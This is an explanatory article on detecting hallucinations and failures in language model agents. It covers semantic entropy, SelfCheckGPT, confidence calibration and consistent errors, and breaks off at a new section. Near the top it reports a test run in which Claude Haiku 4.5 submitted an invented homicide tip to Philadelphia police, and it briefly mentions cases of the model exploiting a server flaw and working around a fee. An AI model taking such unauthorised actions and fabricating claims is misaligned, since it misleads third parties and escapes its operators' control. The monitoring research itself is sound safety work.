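# Black-box probing of language model agents to find failures and flag hallucinations

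## What it means to probe an agent from outside

Black-box probing means testing a computer system using only its inputs and outputs. Researchers, customers and auditors use it on language model agents, programs in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) searches, runs software and takes other actions to complete a task. To learn where an agent tends to fail, testers can give it many questions or tasks before anyone relies on it. They can also build a monitor, which scores the agent's work while it is in use and flags any work whose score passes a threshold. Much of the research concerns hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models present as fact.

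An episode from the summer of 2026 shows how long a failure can go undiscovered. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, and the model filled in the tip form and submitted it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further.

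Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the tip's wording. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions for the test forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit forms.

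According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. The police were not told for another nine days, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published its account on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which does not name the affected organisations. It also covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a fee to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

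Anthropic had full developer access to this model, but the fault was visible in the text alone. Anyone who compared the tip with the web page could have seen that the eyewitness was invented. It seems that no procedure flagged that run in the logs for ten weeks.

### The agent and its trajectory

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a framework for diagnosing agent failures, describes an agent as a language model together with a harness, the software that manages the model's context and controls the order of steps and when the run ends. The harness gives the model its tools and returns the results to it. The same model in two harnesses therefore makes two agents, and a tester has to examine each one because a fault can lie in the model, in the harness or in how they interact.

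Each run of an agent produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of its actions and observations. Huang and colleagues write this as z = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where o₀ is what the agent observes at the start, aᵢ is its i-th action and oᵢ is what it observes after that action.

For example, an agent might answer medical questions for hospital staff. A nurse asks about a dose. The agent searches a drug reference, opens a treatment guideline, reads the relevant page and writes a short answer with a citation. The nurse's question is o₀, the search is a₁, the list of results is o₁, and so on up to the answer. If the answer is wrong, the trajectory may show why. Perhaps the search returned the right page and the agent misread it, or the agent never opened the page it cites.

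### How much an outsider can see

Methods for detecting hallucinations differ in how much access to the model they need. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 such methods, sorts this access into three levels.

Black-box methods use only the text the model returns. Some prompt the model to state how confident it is. Others repeat the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree.

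Gray-box methods also use probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A string of improbable tokens can be a sign that the model was unsure. Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. The benchmark also classifies this measure as gray-box because the benchmark's version weights the answers by their likelihood.

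White-box methods read the model's internals, such as its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes to produce each token. A tester needs the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or at least a developer willing to run the analysis.

Customers of a closed model often see only its text, because the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer, with probabilities only if the developer chooses to include them. With an agent, there may also be a vendor between the customer and the developer. A hospital might buy a medical agent from a vendor that rents the model from its developer. The hospital then sees only the agent's answers, the vendor also sees its searches and page visits, and only the developer can see the model's hidden states. An outside auditor has the same access as the hospital unless the vendor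 or developer grants more. Black-box access can therefore range from final answers alone to whole trajectories.

Seeing only a model's text is a smaller handicap than one might expect. Li and colleagues found in their benchmark that richer access raised the best performance a detector could reach but did not guarantee robust gains, and that a detector's success depended heavily on the task and the model under test. They used open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and only one of their 17 datasets concerns agents, in the form of tool calls. The results are a fair reason to take text-only methods seriously, but they provide little evidence about long runs by the strongest closed models.

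### Probes and verifiers

In black-box work, a probe is a query or task that a tester sends to an agent to learn whether the agent fails on it. Interpretability researchers use the same word for a small classifier that they train on a model's hidden states to detect, for instance, whether the model is about to state a falsehood. OpenHalDet's "hidden-state probes" are such classifiers, and they need white-box access.

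A probe for a question-answering system can be as simple as a question with a known answer, but a probe for an agent needs more. Huang and colleagues define a probe as an executable test with four parts: an environment in which the agent's actions have effects, an instruction, a checker that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. They test the probe itself before they count any failure against an agent. The reference solution must pass, and doing nothing must fail. A separate reviewing agent then looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions, because a probe can pass both checks and still be defective.

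The checker is a verifier, which is anything that decides whether an output is correct. A verifier can be a reference answer, a program, a second model acting as judge, or a person. Every failure rate a tester reports depends on the verifier used. For the medical agent, the verifier might be a pharmacist with the current guidelines, who is reliable but slow, or a language model that compares the agent's answer with an approved one, which is cheap but sometimes wrong.

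### Mapping in advance and flagging live

The distinction between mapping failures in advance and flagging them live applies throughout the subject and depends largely on whether a verifier is available.

To map the medical agent, a tester might collect 2,000 questions whose answers pharmacists have approved, put each to the agent several times, use the verifier to mark the replies and sort the results by topic. The map might show that the agent gets 2% of answers wrong on adult doses of common drugs and 30% wrong on children's doses of antifungals. The second group would be a failure region, a set of similar inputs on which the agent fails much more often than elsewhere. A failure mode, by contrast, is a set of failures with a common cause, whether or not the inputs look alike. The hospital can use the map to choose between products, keep the agent away from some questions or press the vendor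 for a fix. The work can take days because nobody is waiting for any single answer.

Live flagging starts with a question that a nurse has just asked and for which no approved answer exists. The monitor receives the question, the agent's reply, whatever part of the trajectory is visible and perhaps a few extra replies to the same question. It has to return a score within seconds. If the score is above the threshold, the software holds the answer back for a pharmacist or shows it with a warning. A monitor can also act earlier, on the question before the agent has replied or on a run that is still under way. A flag on the finished answer is usually soon enough for an agent that only answers questions, but it may be too late for one that submits forms. In Philadelphia, a flag on the completed run would have shortened the delay, but the tip would already have been in the police records.

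A monitor can also use a map. If the agent failed on many probes about children's doses, the monitor should treat a new question on that subject as suspect even before the agent answers. This inference holds only to the extent that new questions resemble the old probes and the agent stays the same. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, the hospital's map still describes the old agent.

### Hallucination and other failures

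Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable responses to a query. It distinguishes factual hallucinations, which conflict with known facts, from failures to follow the user's instructions and from contradictions or errors of logic.

This definition is clear but very broad. A correct answer of five sentences counts as a hallucination if the user asked for two, and so does "I don't know" unless F(q) includes it. The survey acknowledges that the formula, read literally, counts a correct answer in unfamiliar wording as a hallucination, because it compares strings rather than meanings. The survey also adds a "procedural" kind of hallucination that an outsider could not check for, in which every statement is true but nothing in the training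 data supports it.

A monitor needs a narrower definition of hallucination, which is an output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the sources given to the agent. An answer can be true but unsupported, as when the medical agent gives the right dose but cites a guideline that never mentions it. It can also be supported but false, as when the agent accurately copies a dose from a guideline that has since changed. A verifier that has only the agent's documents can catch the unsupported citation, but it will pass the outdated dose.

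Many agent failures involve no false statement. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent computes a total correctly but stops without saving the report that the task required. In their tests, other agents kept planning a call but never issued it, or continued their research until the run ended and never created the file. An agent can also repeat one search until its budget runs out. A detector that only checks whether statements are true misses these failures. But if the agent that never saved its report tells the user that the report is ready, it has also hallucinated. The Philadelphia tip combined a hallucination, the invented sighting, with an action that the agent should not have taken even if everything on the form had been true.

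### Scoring the monitor

Suppose a monitor scores ten of the medical agent's answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious answers, and a pharmacist then checks all ten. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Subject of the question | Monitor's score | Pharmacist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dose of a rare antibiotic in kidney failure | 0.92 | hallucination |
| 2 | Trial results for a new migraine drug | 0.81 | hallucination |
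| 3 | Interaction of two blood-pressure drugs | 0.74 | correct |
| 4 | Child's dose of an antifungal | 0.66 | hallucination |
| 5 | Safety of a vaccine in pregnancy | 0.58 | correct |
| 6 | Incubation period of measles | 0.41 | correct |
| 7 | First treatment for high blood pressure | 0.33 | correct |
| 8 | Symptoms of low blood sugar | 0.27 | correct |
| 9 | Maximum daily dose of paracetamol | 0.15 | correct |
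| 10 | Dose of a heart drug, from a withdrawn guideline | 0.08 | hallucination |

With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor flags answers 1 to 5. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it flags, is three of four, or 75%. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, is three of five, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it flags, is two of six, or 33%.

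All three figures depend on the threshold. At 0.80, the monitor flags only answers 1 and 2, so precision rises to 100% and there are no false alarms, but recall falls to 50%. At 0.30, it flags two more correct answers and catches no more wrong ones. No useful threshold catches answer 10, because every correct answer scores higher.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. Four hallucinations and six correct answers make 24 pairs. Among the hallucinations, answers 1 and 2 each outscore all six correct answers, answer 4 outscores five and answer 10 outscores none, so the hallucination scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.71. Random guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect monitor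 would score 1. Li and colleagues' benchmark uses AUROC as its main measure, which suits a comparison of detectors. A hospital needs more information because it has to choose one threshold and deal with the resulting alarms.

The share of the monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the table, four answers in ten are hallucinations. Suppose only one in a hundred were, with recall still at 75% and the false-alarm rate still at 33%. Out of 10,000 answers, the monitor would flag 75 of the 100 hallucinations and about 3,300 of the 9,900 correct answers. Precision would drop from 60% to about 2%, even though the monitor's AUROC had not changed, and the pharmacist would read about 45 flagged answers for each real error.

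The scores depend just as much on the verifier. If the pharmacist had used the same withdrawn guideline as the agent, answer 10 would have counted as correct, and the same monitor would have had 100% recall and an AUROC of 0.95 on the same ten answers.

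## Hallucinations that change when the question is asked again

A live monitor has no approved answer to compare a reply with, but it can send the agent the same question again. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token, while at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Repeated answers to one question can therefore differ, and large differences in what they claim are a reason to doubt the first one.

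### Checking each sentence against new samples

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this idea into a detector that needs only text, not a database of facts. They assumed that a model trained on a fact will repeat it across samples, while invented details will vary and contradict each other. For example, a model will almost certainly continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but many professions are about equally likely after "John Smith is a".

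To check a response, SelfCheckGPT draws 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1. It scores each sentence of the original response against these samples, from 0 for well supported to 1 for probably hallucinated. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare them. The method that needs the least compute finds the word in the sentence that occurs least often in the samples. Another uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The most accurate method asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and averages the 20 results.

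For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The study scored each detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing gets the share of wrong sentences, here 73 out of 100. The yes-or-no version scored 93.4 and the NLI version 92.5, while the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. These scores look high partly because most of the sentences contained errors. In a harder test, which left out passages that were pure invention and counted only the detection of entirely wrong sentences, the yes-or-no version scored 53.2, against 29.7 for random guessing.

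Checking one passage of average length, eight sentences, with the yes-or-no version takes 20 extra passages and 160 separate judgements. Manakul and colleagues suggested the NLI version as a practical compromise. Using fewer samples also reduces the number of judgements. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the yes-or-no scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

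### Semantic entropy, step by step

SelfCheckGPT checks whether the samples support a particular sentence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead measured how widely the answers to a question differ in meaning. They wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They set aside consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer each time.

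The method first samples ten answers to the question at temperature 1.

It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. If none matches, it starts a new cluster. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 to check whether one answer entailed another.

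The last step computes the entropy over the clusters:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. In the standard, gray-box version, p(c) comes from the probabilities the model gave the answers in the cluster. The discrete version replaces these with empirical frequencies, found by counting the answers in each cluster (*Mind the Unseen Mass*, 2026). It needs only text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. Since it also needs no reference answer, researchers can use it to steer a search for questions on which an agent fails.

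Suppose a nurse asks for a child's dose of an antifungal and the monitor collects ten answers. Six give 6 mg per kilogram, three give 12 mg per kilogram and one gives 3 mg per kilogram. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is H = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All ten alike | 0 |
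| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All ten different | 2.30 |

This number describes the question, so every answer to it gets the same score. Even if the agent showed the nurse the 6 mg dose and that dose was right, the monitor would still give it a score of 0.90. SelfCheckGPT would give the 6 mg answer a lower score than the 3 mg answer, because more of the samples support 6 mg.

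The method depends heavily on how answers are clustered, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the clustering failed. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate clusters and wrongly predicted a confabulation. A human reader would probably have accepted either answer. In a medical setting, "twice a day" and "every 12 hours, with food" could cause the same false alarm.

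### Splitting up a long answer

Entropy over whole answers stops working when an answer is a paragraph long. If a model writes someone's biography twice, it may begin with family the first time and career the second, and the two texts will not entail each other even if every fact in both is right.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore worked claim by claim. A language model splits the paragraph into factual claims and, for each one, writes six questions that the claim could answer. If the claim is that a course of treatment lasts 14 days, one question might be how long the patient should take the drug. The original model then gives three short new answers to each question. They compute the entropy over these three answers and the original claim, and average it over the six questions.

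They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The discrete version had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim. The method also requires a lot of computation. It generates 18 new answers per claim, or nearly 130 to check a one-paragraph biography with about seven claims.

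For these short answers, they also relaxed the clustering rule so that two answers matched if one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998". But "1998" would also match "3 May 1998", so a vague answer can hide a disagreement between two precise ones.

### The 2024 results and the problem of labels

For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.698 for P(True). Naive entropy treats each wording as a different answer. P(True) shows the model several of its own answers and uses the probability it assigns to its main answer being true as the score.

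These results are for 2023 models answering from memory. Some of the questions came with a passage containing the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes when they had them. The results may not apply to an agent that looks things up before it answers.

An AUROC also depends on how wrong answers were identified. In this study, GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. Many other studies have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap originally designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, calculates the fraction of the answer (P) and of the reference (R) that this sequence makes up, and combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). A common rule labels any answer that scores below 0.3 a hallucination.

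The rule can misclassify both correct and wrong answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", then P is 1/6, R is 1 and the score is 0.29, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the answer is "1 October 1996", the score is 0.67, so the wrong date counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared hallucination labels from ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge with the verdicts of three annotators on 200 answers from a Mistral model. The annotators considered 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge labelled. ROUGE's agreement with the annotators was 0.14, and the judge's was 0.72. The sample deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

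The choice of labels greatly changed the detectors' scores. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model. On real search queries answered by Mistral, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that percentage is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy was steadier. Averaged over three datasets, its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 on a Llama model.

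Length explains part of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens scored below the ROUGE threshold whether or not they were right, so any detector that tends to flag long answers scores well against ROUGE labels. In one experiment, duplicating the sentences in the answers raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

But wrong answers also tended to be longer when the judge did the labelling. The average length of several sampled answers, used as a hallucination score, had a mean AUROC of 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral. Semantic entropy reached 0.773 and 0.732. On Mistral, clustering answers by meaning therefore gained only about 0.02 over counting tokens. A hospital considering a detector should ask how much better it does than answer length on the hospital's own questions.

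### Asking for a confidence instead

Repeated sampling multiplies the cost of every answer. With ten samples, semantic entropy requires ten extra answers and between 18 and 90 entailment checks, depending on how many clusters form. A small NLI model can do the checks with little compute. Generating the samples in parallel saves time, but the customer still pays for all of them.

With an agent, each sample may be a full run with its own searches and page visits. Some runs are unsafe to repeat. Running the Philadelphia task ten more times to see whether the eyewitness story changed could have sent the police ten more tips. A vendor could avoid this by replaying the task in a copy of the environment, or by resampling only the final answer from the pages the agent had already read. Resampling only the answer takes less computation but would not show that the agent had searched for the wrong thing.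 A customer who can only send questions to the finished agent can do neither.

An alternative to repeating the question is verbalised confidence, in which the model outputs a probability that its answer is right. This needs only one call and a few extra tokens. It would be an excellent signal if the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

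The confidence scores that models state are often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, answer close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Such scores are of little use to a monitor, because no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when both score near the maximum. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, reinforcement learning can make calibration worse.

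Larger models can also be poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence and graded them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than the "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

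*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence and that results change with the wording of the prompt. It also concludes that combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in OpenHalDet. On Llama-3.2-3B, verbalised confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.58, while three methods that compare samples, two of them versions of SelfCheckGPT, scored between 0.68 and 0.69. But on question answering with Qwen3-14B, verbalised confidence beat all three with 0.64.

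### Repeated sampling in 2026

Semantic entropy did much worse in OpenHalDet than in the 2024 study. Its average AUROC for the four main models was between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering and between 0.51 and 0.62 on mathematics. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, which used the same samples, scored between 0.63 and 0.74 on question answering and between 0.61 and 0.81 on mathematics.

Li and colleagues used five samples per question, while Farquhar and colleagues used ten, and they tested different models. The form of the answers may also matter, because the 2024 study asked for one brief sentence and OpenHalDet asked for step-by-step solutions to the mathematics problems. Two correct solutions that use different steps may not entail each other, and semantic entropy would count them as a disagreement.

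On very small models, the signal can even reverse. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with five samples per question. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.638, but semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for hallucinations, so a monitor that flags high entropy would have tended to flag correct answers. Checking the score on some labeled answers from the same agent can reveal such a reversal before the monitor is installed.

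The best evidence on stronger models comes from the bank BNY. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 detection methods on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Their seven datasets ranged from trivia to financial summaries and handwritten cheques. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several datasets it was no better than chance.

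The main reason was that the samples often fell into a single cluster, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% of the hallucinated queries on a set of ambiguous questions and for 99% on the financial summaries. Some of the missed hallucinations must be errors that the model repeated in every sample, but the clustering probably hid others. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, instead of testing for entailment. Two summaries that differ in a single figure can easily end up in the same cluster.

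Another of their methods, which uses the degree of similarity between samples directly instead of sorting them into clusters, supports this reading. On GPT-5.4 it scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for standard semantic entropy, so the samples must have differed in ways that the clustering did not capture. On GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same method scored only 0.47 and 0.58.

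A different remedy estimates how many meanings the sample has missed. If a model gives some answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. The Good–Turing correction estimates the true number of meanings as KN/(N − n₁), where K is the number of clusters, N the number of samples and n₁ the number of clusters with only one answer. For the 6, 3 and 1 split, this gives 30/9, or 3.3 meanings instead of 3. When all ten answers are in one cluster, it gives exactly 1, so the correction changes nothing in the case where it is most needed. On GPT-5.4, semantic entropy with this correction never differed from the standard version by more than 0.025.

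Disagreement between samples can also be harmless. One of the ambiguous questions is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A monitor that flags every disagreement will flag this question even if each answer is correct in some jurisdiction.

Pawar and colleagues got better results by adding token probabilities, which makes the method gray-box in OpenHalDet's terms. Their "Stacked" method trains a classifier on both token probabilities and differences in meaning. It came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons and was within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20, but it needs labeled examples from the same kind of task. Most datasets had 200 questions or fewer, and on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

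Token probabilities also helped identify some hallucinations when all ten samples fell into one cluster, meaning the model appeared to give the same answer each time. On six of the seven datasets, token-level uncertainty in these cases was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had lower uncertainty than the median correct answer, so neither repeated sampling nor token probabilities indicated an error.

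## Wrong answers that the model repeats

One question in Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has fever and joint pain, and is being tested for Lyme disease. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3 8B this question several times, shuffling the multiple-choice options each time. The base version's choice changed with the order of the options. The version tuned to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy. A monitor that looks for disagreement between repeated answers could have flagged the base version but not the tuned one.

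### Where the argument fails

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both assume that a model will repeat an answer it has learned and will give different answers when it hasn't learned one. If both assumptions hold, disagreement among the answers indicates an error, and agreement indicates a correct answer.

The monitor raises a false alarm when a model's correct answers differ, as with the question about the size of a jury, which has more than one. It misses an error when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. This can happen because the model learned a common misconception from its training data, or because one wrong answer is far more probable than any other.

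In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if 15 new samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. In tests on Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as model size increased. Other errors became much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

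On four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when all the wrong answers varied across samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 when all were consistent. An AUROC below 0.5 is expected for consistent errors. Suppose a model's samples all agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and vary on the other 20%. A consistent error has zero entropy, so it ties with the first group and scores below the second. Ties count half, so the AUROC is half of 80%, or 0.40.

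### The Detectability Gap

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write one token after another, while LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. Each model was given 200 to 1,050 questions from each of three trivia datasets and answered every question three times. A question counted as hallucinated if none of the three responses contained an accepted answer. The error was classed as repeated (a "Ghost") if at least two responses matched, and as varying ("Flickering") if all three differed.

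When asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, for example, LLaDA answered "baseball" three times, but the correct answer is football. Some labels are less clear. When asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that there are several cathedrals with that name and that it could not determine the answer. The study lists this as a repeated hallucination, though many readers would call the reply reasonable.

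Disagreement between the three answers had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones. This comparison is partly circular, because it sorts errors by agreement and then tests a detector that measures agreement, which more or less guarantees a large gap. With three samples, an error counts as varying only if no two answers match, which also gives the highest possible disagreement score. The correlation between the sorting statistic and the detector's score was between −0.94 and −1.00.

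Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the same two groups and changed the detector. One new score measured how few content words the full responses shared, and the other measured the distance between their embeddings.

| Score | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varying errors | Gap within each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers | 0.34–0.55 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.35–0.46 |
| Difference in words | 0.46–0.75 | 0.69–0.88 | 0.13–0.29 |
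| Difference in embeddings | 0.53–0.81 | 0.63–0.89 | 0.08–0.26 |

The gap shrank by about half but remained positive in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Repeated errors also became easier to detect, probably because the surrounding text varied even when the answer did not.

The new scores still use the same three responses that determined the groups. For a stricter test, the team sampled 18 LLaDA responses to each of 150 questions, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained on two datasets but nearly disappeared on the third, PopQA, where it fell to 0.07 for words and 0.02 for embeddings.

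Repeated errors made up 16% to 30% of Dream's hallucinations and 59% to 77% of those from the other three models. These shares depend heavily on how the program matches answers. When Darshan and colleagues required each answer to entail the other, the overall range dropped from 16–77% to 7–56%. That rule may be too strict, since it would treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so the true shares probably lie in between.

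The mix of errors can change a detector's overall score even when its performance on repeated errors stays the same. If g is the share of hallucinations that are repeated errors, then:

AUROC = g × AUROC(repeated) + (1 − g) × AUROC(varying)

On the TriviaQA dataset, disagreement had an AUROC of about 0.51 on repeated errors from both Qwen and Dream. But g was 0.77 for Qwen and 0.30 for Dream, so the overall AUROC was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.77 for Dream. Someone who chose this monitor based on the Dream result would find that it detects errors less well on Qwen.

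### Confident errors after tuning

Most customers use models that developers have tuned to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this tuning makes confident errors much more common. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their tuned versions on 22,267 trivia questions. They counted an error as confident if the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 such errors each, and their tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many, from 560 to 2,061 each.

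The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B and another lists 924. But confident errors clearly increase with tuning, including within a single training run. For a Llama model whose intermediate versions are public, the count rose from 63 to 258, 621 and then 852 over three successive stages of tuning.

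For two tuned models, the team took 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers and drew ten samples for each question. Agreement between the samples distinguished errors from correct answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 on Mistral-7B and 0.516 on Qwen3-8B. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made the samples more varied but increased the AUROC to only 0.548 and 0.525.

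This result follows partly from how the answers were selected. At temperature 1, a three-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of coming up again, whether it is right or wrong. Confident errors were only about 11% of the tuned Mistral model's errors and 13% of Qwen's. Disagreement may still catch many of the other errors, but a customer who sees only text cannot tell which answers belong to the confident group.

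### Consistency and correctness

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors measure consistency, not correctness. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice benchmarks while varying the form of the prompt, for instance by reordering the options. Accuracy hardly changed even though individual answers did. On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% throughout but changed its answer on 61% of the questions.

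They then tested whether each of four simple detection scores, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, differed on average between correct and incorrect answers. They ran the same test on answers that stayed the same across prompts and answers that changed. Across three benchmarks, the difference between stable and changing answers was significant at the 5% level in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was significant in six of 12.

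Six out of 12 is too many to support the claim that the detectors do not track correctness at all. On one benchmark, the SelfCheckGPT version separated correct from incorrect answers better than it separated stable from changing ones. The evidence for the claim is strongest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular myths, where most errors were stable and none of the four scores separated correct from incorrect answers. The study did not test newer detectors or free-form answers.

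### Rephrasing the question

A monitor can change the question instead of repeating it word for word. If the answer depends on the wording, this can detect errors that identical prompts would miss. In the Lyme disease example, shuffling the options showed that the base model was guessing. Shuffling did not help with the tuned model, and on TruthfulQA most errors remained when the prompt changed.

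Rephrasing questions also raises false alarms. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models typically answered 25% to 30% of questions correctly, but only 15% to 20% both correctly and consistently. A monitor that flags every change would therefore flag the correct answers that changed with the wording. Ganesh and colleagues would accept this, because they regard such answers as lucky.

A more direct version of the check is to ask the model about a claim and its opposite. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which a tester can detect without knowing the right answer. But the check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

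### Asking several different models

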